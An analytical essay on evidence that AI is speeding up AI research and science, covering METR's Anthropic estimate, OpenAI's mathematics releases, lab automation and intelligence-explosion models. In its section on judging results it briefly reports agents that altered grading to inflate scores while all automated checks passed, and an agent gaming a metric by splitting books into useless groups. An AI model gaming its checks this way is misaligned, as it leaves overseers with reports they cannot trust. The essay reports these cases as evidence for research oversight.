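Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared coding activity with the software that developers released. MIT Sloan's account of their study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that AI raised activity by up to 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Releases may have become bigger, but if they had also become much more useful, more people would probably have downloaded them.

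OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own measurement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so a task counted as a success can still take up a researcher's attention.

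Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are the strongest case of agents finishing a project. In April 2026, the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers.

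Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, but they worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a normal week. Their compute was still cheap, at about $18,000 or $22.50 an hour, and they designed all the experiments themselves.

The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents had a reliable score to improve, which is what a search needs most. Claude also has one in a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, where it has to make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these multiples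 depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves and are not speedups of real training.

Agents did less well on research without such a number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been remarkable two years earlier, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers are only case studies, but the judges knew the questions well, and the agents had no score to indicate what those judges would accept.

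Anthropic has tried to measure this sort of judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent that replaced the researcher throughout would therefore do better where the researcher had gone wrong, but worse where the researcher's move was already strong.

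### The pace at one laboratory

METR published the most direct measurement so far on 5 November 2026. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to late October, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and says the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

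The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast. The answer changes with the set of models:

| Models included | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at the time of its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| The same plus newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
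| Other laboratories' models as well | 1.4 times |

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased internal models rule out the possibility that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then went on rising at the old rate. Someone with only public data could reasonably conclude that this was what happened.

The last row is open to two interpretations. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its rise came from catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the other companies' earlier models were tuned more heavily to these benchmarks, their old scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

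A total's growth can also speed up when none of its parts' growth does, because the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds this in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total would push the combined rate towards tenfold even if each company kept to its own trend. This shift may explain much of the acceleration in revenue, which is sometimes cited as a sign that AI progress is accelerating.

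METR also had to work out what caused the speedup at Anthropic. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Its best guess is that about 80 per cent of the current speedup comes from the use of AI, mostly by researchers who use it as an assistant. If one takes 80 per cent of a doubling in proportional terms, AI's own contribution is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

which is also the figure that Globaia reports from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This helps with an apparent contradiction. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and thezvi gives its estimate as at least 1.5 times. METR's doubling includes other causes. Its estimate of AI's part is still below two, so the two findings are compatible, although the uncertainty around both is large.

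Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR did the investigation, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had not said whether it had crossed the threshold when the report came out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much, and he promised a report on where the company stood against the policy.

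Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. As thezvi notes, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in the estimate's favour.

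METR itself points out other weaknesses in the estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Ramez Naam is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. He and METR looked at different companies and different kinds of work. A laboratory's models could improve quickly on well-specified tasks and hardly at all on the messier ones that make up much of research. The agents in the finished projects showed roughly the same pattern.

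### How 12 can be 2

A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the laboratory sound incompatible, but they need not be, even if the staff are right about their own work. Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of a researcher's job 12 times as fast and leaves the other 40 per cent alone. The whole job then goes

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/12} \approx 2.2$$

times as fast. People asked how much AI helps are likely to think of the tasks where they use it, although the other 40 per cent now takes up almost nine tenths of their time.

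Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slow part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic says it has already seen one sign of this: human review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code, as also happened at He and colleagues' company. Anthropic also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Waiting for compute can further widen the gap between the staff's gain and the laboratory's.

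Automating the remaining work would remove the limit. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks help with the review queue, but someone else would still have to find the other two thirds of such bugs.

### A jump or a loop?

METR's result shows that progress at Anthropic sped up, probably mainly because of AI, but it doesn't show that the gains compound. Two straight lines, with slopes of 15 and 29 points a year, are as consistent with a single jump as with the start of a feedback loop, an objection Globaia credits to Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who write for the publication Scheme. One unusually large training run, for example, could have raised the scores once.

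There is some evidence for a loop. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing over time, and the share of work that Claude leads rose every month from March to August. But that share measures who leads the work, so it could keep rising without the pace of research changing. The next year of scores should be more informative. Anthropic's models will gain about 29 points again if the speedup was a single jump, and clearly more if it was the start of a loop. In the second case, feedback strength can be calculated from a measured research gain instead of a survey.

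None of these measurements separates the harness's contribution from the model's. Anthropic's staff compare their week with an imagined one without AI, which removes both the model and the harness. The automation index rates what Claude does inside the company's tools. METR attributes 80 per cent of the speedup to "AI", which includes both. The automated alignment researchers, which shared findings through their harness, were tested as a single combination of model, harness and scoring rule.

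A laboratory could separate the effects of the model and the harness fairly cheaply by randomly assigning teams, for a few weeks, to each of the four combinations of last year's or this year's model with last year's or this year's harness. METR's experience suggests that the hard part would be getting researchers to accept the old tools.

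## What stands between more AI research and more science?

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can do eight months' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those eight months shrink to 0.8, but the other two stay as they were. The project now takes 2.8 months, so it goes

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two months, a speedup of 5. This is Amdahl's law again, the rule that lets a twelvefold gain for researchers become a twofold gain for their laboratory.

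Once AI's share is down to 0.8 months, most of the remaining time is in the other two months. Halving those brings the project down to 1.8 months, a speedup of 5.6, which is more than infinitely fast AI could achieve if they stayed the same. But if AI's results are harder to check than a person's, and the original two months become three, the speedup drops to 2.6.

Charles Jones finds a similar limit for the whole economy. He estimates that automating all cognitive labour, roughly a third of output, would raise output by only 50 per cent (cited in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, *AI in Science*, 2026). The formula gives the same answer, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

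But Amdahl's law treats the slow part as a fixed amount of work, and better work early on can reduce it. Agrawal and colleagues model the productivity of science as a product of four stages:

$$\omega = \alpha \cdot \beta \cdot \gamma \cdot \delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is how good a team is at finding questions, $\beta$ at finding ideas, $\gamma$ at designing solutions and $\delta$ at testing them. A weak stage lowers the whole product, but a gain at one stage can make up for slowness at another. For example, if one idea in ten survives a month-long test, a discovery takes ten months of testing on average. If one in four of AI's ideas survives, the average falls to four months, even though each test still takes a month.

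Harnesses and tools could therefore shrink the last fifth of a project by speeding up the slow steps or reducing how many are needed. How well this works depends on what the slow steps are.

### Checking proofs

Google DeepMind calls AI agents "conjecture machines" because they make ideas easy to produce, while testing those ideas remains slow and expensive. This problem should be smallest in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

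On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had the model try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

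Reading them takes much longer. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, all 722 would take one person almost 14 years.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. The rest have only a written argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

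OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The company also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn had a Lean proof, thezvi notes. This is only weak evidence that machine checking keeps errors out, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the results lacked a Lean proof anyway.

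A correct result may also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the machine-checked manuscripts first.

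The best reply to all this is that AI can do the checking too. In August, OpenAI published ten results on open problems, and its model wrote a Lean proof of each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, though people helped to write the manuscripts. In September, the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took 88 hours to develop the argument and another 17, about a sixth of the total, to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

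Other proofs are much harder to formalise. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof that settled a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised in Lean.

A shared library of proved theorems could directly speed up checking, the slow part of research. Once the library contains a deep theorem, later proofs can cite it in a line. Checking those proofs then takes less work, and agents can get reliable feedback on harder problems. How quickly checking will get easier is an open question, but such a library is a more convincing way for accumulated work to speed up discovery than written lessons have been so far.

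Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes this point about the August results.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript about one of their favourite problems, Infobae reports. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with breakthroughs arriving faster than people can review them. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted calls the release the start of a process, because people still need time to fit the results into what they know (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026).

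How much a lack of human understanding slows research depends on whether people or models do the next piece of work. A mathematician can't easily build on a proof that nobody understands, but a model might be able to. If it can, human understanding would no longer limit the number of new theorems, though it would still limit what people gain from them.

### Running experiments

Outside mathematics and computing, most ideas need a physical test, which can take much longer than proposing the idea. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for proposing hypotheses, it produced five possible explanations within two days and ranked his team's unpublished one first.

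The list of explanations would have saved Penadés years, according to Google DeepMind. But a laboratory with only the list would still have had to test it. Penadés's team had already done the experiments that showed the first explanation was right.

A good list of candidates does reduce the number of tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs from his own reading that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three more. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. That is encouraging, but five drugs is a tiny sample. If the two successes had been spread at random among the five, there would have been a 30 per cent chance that both were Co-Scientist's. Drugs that work in cells also may not work in patients.

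A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has connected an AI system to robots to study brewer's yeast. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns, combined these with chemical measurements, and produced 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for the robots.

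The computer produced far more hypotheses than the researchers tested, and they selected ones about five of the 16 amino acids. People also set the scope and the safety limits, carried plates of samples between machines and restocked supplies.

Some answers were valuable because they were negative. The system had predicted that glutamate, an amino acid, would protect yeast from formic acid, but the experiment didn't support the proposed mechanism. An analysis of the new measurements pointed to another compound, aminoadipate. In the next experiment, the growth of yeast exposed to formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each millimolar (a unit of concentration) of aminoadipate added. The researchers believe nobody had shown this before.

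The stored results also saved the laboratory an experiment. The system proposed that another amino acid, proline, would help yeast resist formic acid. An earlier experiment had used proline as a control, so the database already held the relevant measurements, and they contradicted the idea. The system therefore gave the new experiment a low priority. Accumulated results removed a slow step in this case, but one avoided experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

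Robots can also make the steps faster. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, does research roughly 100 times as fast as a person. But when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work can stop until a graduate student wakes up and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but warns that they are expensive and suit only some fields. They also can't speed up cell growth or chemical reactions.

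That last limit matters most when each experiment depends on the one before. If an experiment takes a week, a laboratory with 100 robots can run 5,200 a year, but no more than 52 in sequence. More robots help a laboratory to screen a long list of drugs, but they help much less with a discovery like the aminoadipate one, where nobody could have chosen the last experiment before seeing the result of the first.

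### Judging the results

The A-Lab also shows that an experiment can be finished without establishing a result. In 2023, its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. Sisson reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal later corrected the paper.

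Wang and colleagues, who audited 21 automated research systems, distinguish *workflow closure* from *scientific closure*. A system reaches workflow closure when it can go from an idea to a finished, evaluated paper without human help. Scientific closure also requires that the work meet several aims that no single score can capture, that validators outside the system check it, and that other researchers have a way to challenge and reuse it.

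In 15 of the 21 systems, validation was internal, for example through the system's own review, a related model or a benchmark. In 19, the process ended with a score, a report or a paper-like document, and other researchers had no established way to respond. Wang and colleagues object mainly to relying on internal checks alone, because a reviewer that resembles the model it reviews tends to miss the same errors.

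Automation can also hide failures that a person doing the work would have noticed. When agents in The Agentic Scientist changed the grading to inflate their scores, every automated check passed. A manuscript with tidy tables can look just as good even if the experiment behind it went wrong. Careless writing used to give reviewers some warning, but Google DeepMind points out that AI has made writing quality an unreliable guide to the quality of the research.

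Outsiders also need to know how researchers got a result in order to judge it. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each mathematics problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland argues that people should treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can repeat the work. He also wants to see the problems the model failed to solve. There were about 4,000 problems and 372 families of results, so those failures probably make up most of the evidence about what the model can do.

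Wang and colleagues think designers can fix these problems, and give examples from outside their main group. Robin, a system that looks for new treatments, accepts a candidate drug only after a laboratory test confirms it. CRISPR-GPT, which helps plan gene-editing experiments, can't pass certain points without an expert's approval. These checks limit the systems' speed, because they must wait for the test or the expert.

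AI may learn to do the judging. Agrawal and colleagues assume that, for about the next ten years, human judgement will remain necessary where data are sparse, but they don't claim to have shown this. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because Claude already did better than the researchers where they had gone wrong, though not where they had chosen well. If AI takes over this judgement, choosing what to study next could move from the slow fifth of a project to the fast part. Independent checking would be harder to automate, because even a very capable AI judge can share the blind spots of the agent it is judging.

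### How feedback differs between fields

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) attributes much of the difference between fields to the feedback they provide. In mathematics and program search, an agent can try huge numbers of candidates because checking each one costs almost nothing and often takes moments. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only a partial answer.

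The table extends this comparison. Its entries are rough, and projects within a field vary a great deal.

| Field | Cost of a check | Delay | How far to trust the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with Lean | Very low once the proof is in Lean; getting it there can be a huge job | Hours for the Navier–Stokes proof | Almost completely, for the formal statement |
| Mathematics, without Lean | A specialist's time | Until a specialist is free | Usually, though errors get through |
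| Software | Very low for automatic tests | Seconds to hours | Only for what the tests cover |
| Machine learning | Computing time | Five minutes for a small model, days for a large one | The score is clear, but an agent can raise it without a real improvement |
| Laboratory biology | Staff, materials and equipment | As long as the cells need | Results vary, and may not hold in patients |
| Clinical research | Very high | Months to years | It measures what matters, but patients differ, so a trial needs many of them |

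Waiting for results limits how much an agent can learn from experience. An agent that gets a result every five minutes can run about 105,000 experiments in a year, each building on the last. If each experiment takes a week, it can run only 52. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes at least that long to give one result. Even if memory worked equally well in every field, a harness for biology would collect tested lessons far more slowly than one for AI research.

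This may also be why the evidence that harnesses improve research comes mostly from programming and machine learning. The same gains may not appear in medicine at the same rate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars. He thinks AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues quote him but advise some caution about such forecasts, because the heads of AI companies benefit when investors believe them.

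Slow fields can speed up if a good prediction can replace a test. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has done this for one kind of measurement, the shape of a protein. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers know when they need another method. But AlphaFold was trained on a large collection of protein shapes worked out by experiment over decades. Researchers in fields without such a collection have to run the slow tests first.

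### When errors enter the shared record

A shared record saves time because agents can use a result without repeating the work behind it. For the same reason, an error in the record can spread to everything that uses it.

Noisy tests can put a surprising number of errors there. Imagine a laboratory that tests all 1,933 of the yeast hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The test confirms 90 per cent of the true ones, but it also wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones:

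$$100 \times 0.90 = 90 \text{ true}, \qquad 1{,}833 \times 0.05 \approx 92 \text{ false}$$

The test gives the right answer about 95 per cent of the time, yet half of the confirmed findings are wrong. If agents plan their next experiments around those findings, half of the plans will be based on a wrong result.

The laboratory could fix most of this by testing the 182 confirmed findings again. About 81 true ones and 5 false ones would remain, for only 9 per cent more work. However, this works only if the two tests are prone to different errors. If a contaminated chemical caused the false results, repeating the test with the same chemical will confirm them again.

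One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three OpenAI manuscripts, a small real example of how an error spreads. Townsend told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised and expects more errors to come to light.

References to papers that don't exist are a related problem in published science. An analysis of nearly 2.5 million papers, also reported by Retraction Watch, found such references in about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. The analysis doesn't show how many later papers relied on these errors.

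Corrections may also fail to reach AI systems. Rambler's *ChatGPT игнорирует научные опровержения* describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other known problems. They repeated each request 30 times, and none of the 6,510 answers mentioned a problem. That model is long out of date, and current agents can look a paper up. But part of the cause is that journals often mark retractions badly and don't link them to the original paper.

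Checking every entry can protect a library of mathematical proofs. In one project on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, agents build a shared collection of proofs, and Lean rechecks each contribution before it goes in, so a careless or hostile agent can't add a false proof. Another project, Lean Pool, also replaces human reviewers with automatic checks and a language model's judgement so that it can grow faster. Reservoir lists it at about 900,000 lines. Such a library could still fill up with correct proofs of badly stated or useless theorems.

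Other fields have no equivalent of Lean, but they can record where each finding came from. The Chalmers database keeps every result with its hypothesis, its protocol and the prompts behind it. If someone later discovers that a chemical was contaminated, the researchers can in principle find every conclusion that depended on it.

AutoSci quarantines doubtful entries for the same reason, but its evaluation didn't test whether this works. Researchers could test it directly by planting a false finding in the shared memory of one group of agents but not another, then measuring how many later experiments relied on it and how long the agents took to remove it. A contradictory result might turn up within minutes in machine learning, but in clinical research the false finding could guide other work for years before a trial exposed it.

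## How fast could scientific output grow?

If AI makes AI research several times as fast over the next few years, science as a whole could go one of three ways. In a *one-time speed-up*, research gets faster, then stays at the new pace or slows again. In an *uneven boom*, output rises steeply in fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and much less elsewhere. In a *broad takeoff*, most of science, including laboratory biology and medicine, makes progress within months that would have taken years at the old rate.

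Total output is a poor guide to which of these is happening. Imagine that a tenth of all research results come from fields with cheap checking. AI makes those fields 20 times as productive and everything else 1.2 times as productive. The total becomes

$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1.2 \approx 3.1$$

times what it was. Output has tripled, although the fields that used to produce nine tenths of it are only 20 per cent faster.

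### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues explain how AI research could advance much faster than other work. In their account, the feedback loop depends on *narrow* capabilities, the ones AI needs to find better algorithms. The loop's effect on the wider economy depends on *broad* capabilities, which better algorithms may improve much less. An agent could become very good at speeding up training runs but no better at planning a clinical trial.

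A small difference in elasticity compounds. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises narrow capabilities by 0.8 per cent and broad ones by 0.2 per cent. After ten doublings of efficiency, narrow capabilities are $2^{8} = 256$ times as high and broad ones $2^{2} = 4$ times as high. Real measurements can diverge in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, at predicting text, but science has not become 700 times as fast.

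They also consider a case in which AI gets much better at some kinds of optimisation but can't find other kinds of algorithmic improvement. In that case, the loop inside AI research also stalls.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating research and development isn't sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. AI research has unusually clean measures, so automated researchers may mostly improve what those measures capture. In a small-scale example, an agent at Amazon raised its score by splitting books into uselessly small groups.

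Automated researchers could probably improve AI in the areas where it is still weak. If models are poor at chemistry, the researchers could collect chemical data and train a model on it. But chemical data come from slow experiments, so the boom in scientific output would spread to different fields at very different speeds.

Adoption adds a further delay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster progress in models and their harnesses from the effects on society, which depend on deployment, adoption and other bottlenecks. Its author suspects that better AI will remove fewer of those barriers than people often assume.

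### A large speed-up without runaway feedback

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a technical note on the Alignment Forum that automating AI research could matter a lot even if the feedback is too weak for an intelligence explosion. With his median estimates for most quantities, but a feedback strength, $r$, of only 0.7, his calculation gave 3.5 years of AI progress in the first year after full automation. Compute stays fixed in this calculation, so the whole gain comes from better software. The 3.5-year figure appears in *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a commentary that seems to be machine-written.

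Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* defines $r$ as the growth rate of research output divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If $r$ is 0.7 and inputs grow by 10 per cent a year, software improves by 7 per cent a year.

This $r$ is the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$ in the Jones equation. It is easily confused with Ord's exponent, $1 + \lambda - \beta$, because both have a threshold for runaway growth at 1. A laboratory with $\lambda$ at 0.35 and $\beta$ at 0.5 has an $r$ of 0.7 and an exponent of 0.85. One with $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 1.43 also has an $r$ of 0.7, but an exponent of 0.57. An $r$ of 0.7 therefore means that progress will slow down on fixed compute, but it doesn't determine how quickly.

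A simple calculation shows how weak feedback can still produce a remarkable first year. Suppose software used to double in efficiency once a year. When AI takes over the research, it works so much faster that the first doubling takes 1.5 months. Suppose also that twice as much AI labour does twice as much research. With $r$ at 0.7, each doubling needs $2^{1/0.7} \approx 2.7$ times as much research as the one before. The AI researchers have meanwhile become twice as productive, so the doubling takes 2.7/2, or about 1.35 times as long. The table gives the number of doublings in each year for this case and two others:

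| Year after automation | $r$ = 0.4 | $r$ = 0.7 | $r$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8 |

In the middle column, software makes four and a half years' worth of progress in one year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. By the fourth year, progress is slightly slower than before automation. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the sudden addition of a huge workforce, which can happen only once.

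Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. It points out that with compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress in one year means six years of software progress. The 4.5 doublings in the table are therefore equivalent to a little over two years of AI progress.

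Greenblatt's figure also assumes a jump from no automation to full automation. But earlier AI systems will already have sped up the research and made some of the easier discoveries. Roughly adjusting for this reduces the 3.5 years to about 2.5.

The tool in Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, asks the same question on the assumption that compute keeps growing. Two things then make software progress faster. The AI workforce grows with the supply of chips, which is faster than a company can hire people. Each improvement in software also makes the AI researchers better, which leads to a smaller further improvement, and so on. If each round is half as large as the one before, the total is

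$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2$$

times the original push. At 0.9, the multiplier would be 10, still without runaway feedback. Davidson calls his inputs quick best guesses. They make software progress 3.3 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole a little over twice as fast, because the growth of compute doesn't change.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reaches a much larger estimate by imagining companies with the same total compute but different amounts of time. A normal company has 10 million top-end chips for a year. A slow company has 500 million of the same chips, but only about a week to use them. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less, because its staff couldn't think of, run and learn from enough experiments in a week. An automated company, whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, has roughly the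 same advantage over the normal company as the normal company has over the slow one. The essay concludes that automation should speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of twentyfold.

The comparison is a good argument that more time to think helps even on a fixed compute budget. It is weaker as an estimate of how much it helps, because it assumes that going from a year to 50 years helps about as much as going from a week to a year. If a year is enough to plan most useful experiments, extra thinking time will help less.

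Forethought's simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it makes at least ten. They assume that AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable ones who think 30 times as fast, which is a very strong assumption. Forethought says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Some estimates of $r$ are above 1 and others are below it, and all are based on poor data. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counts of published papers miss ideas that move between fields or from universities to companies, so researchers would learn more from targeted experiments.

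None of these calculations treats harnesses separately. Forethought counts them as part of software, along with algorithms, data and fine-tuning. If harness gains run out quickly on a fixed model, as most experiments suggest, they could add to the early jump but contribute little later.

Memory may matter more for whether the jump in scientific output happens at all. If models gain tacit knowledge only in training, as Lee argues, even fully automated research would advance only as fast as new models are released.

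All these figures describe AI progress, and science would speed up by less. In the ten-month project from the previous section, AI that did its eight months of work ten times as fast cut the total to 2.8 months, making the whole project 3.6 times as fast. If 3.5 years of progress made AI 35 times as fast at its share, the project would still take about 2.2 months, which is only about a fifth less time and about 4.5 times as fast as the original.

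### What different forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to the idea that it will automate its own research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but thinks a small model might train its successor within a year or two.

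His main reason is that AI research is mostly methodical work. A team takes a system that works, makes it bigger, finds what breaks and fixes it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. AI has meanwhile become much better at the routine parts. On CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of Kaggle contests, the best score rose from 16.9 per cent in October 2024 to 64.4 per cent in February 2026.

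The top systems on both benchmarks ran inside a harness, and Clark also points to products in which one agent supervises several others. But the models changed along with the harnesses, so these scores can't show how much the harnesses contributed.

The tasks also have definite answers, and Clark acknowledges that they leave out inventing radical new ideas, which he thinks AI can't yet do. When researchers had a Gemini model attempt about 700 problems posed by Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, of which they considered one interesting. In a test of how well agents can fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for human teams. Clark argues that uncreative AI could still improve itself, but more slowly.

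His forecast is also about what AI could do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may keep doing research that AI is able to do, because adoption is slow or the law requires a person to do it. Even a system that builds its successor without people could take as long as people did.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent, about half of Clark's estimate. He had previously put it at around 15 per cent, and he warns that his guesses are unstable. He has also sharply raised his short-term expectations for AI on big programming jobs that are easy and cheap to check. If he is right about both, an uneven boom would come well before full automation.

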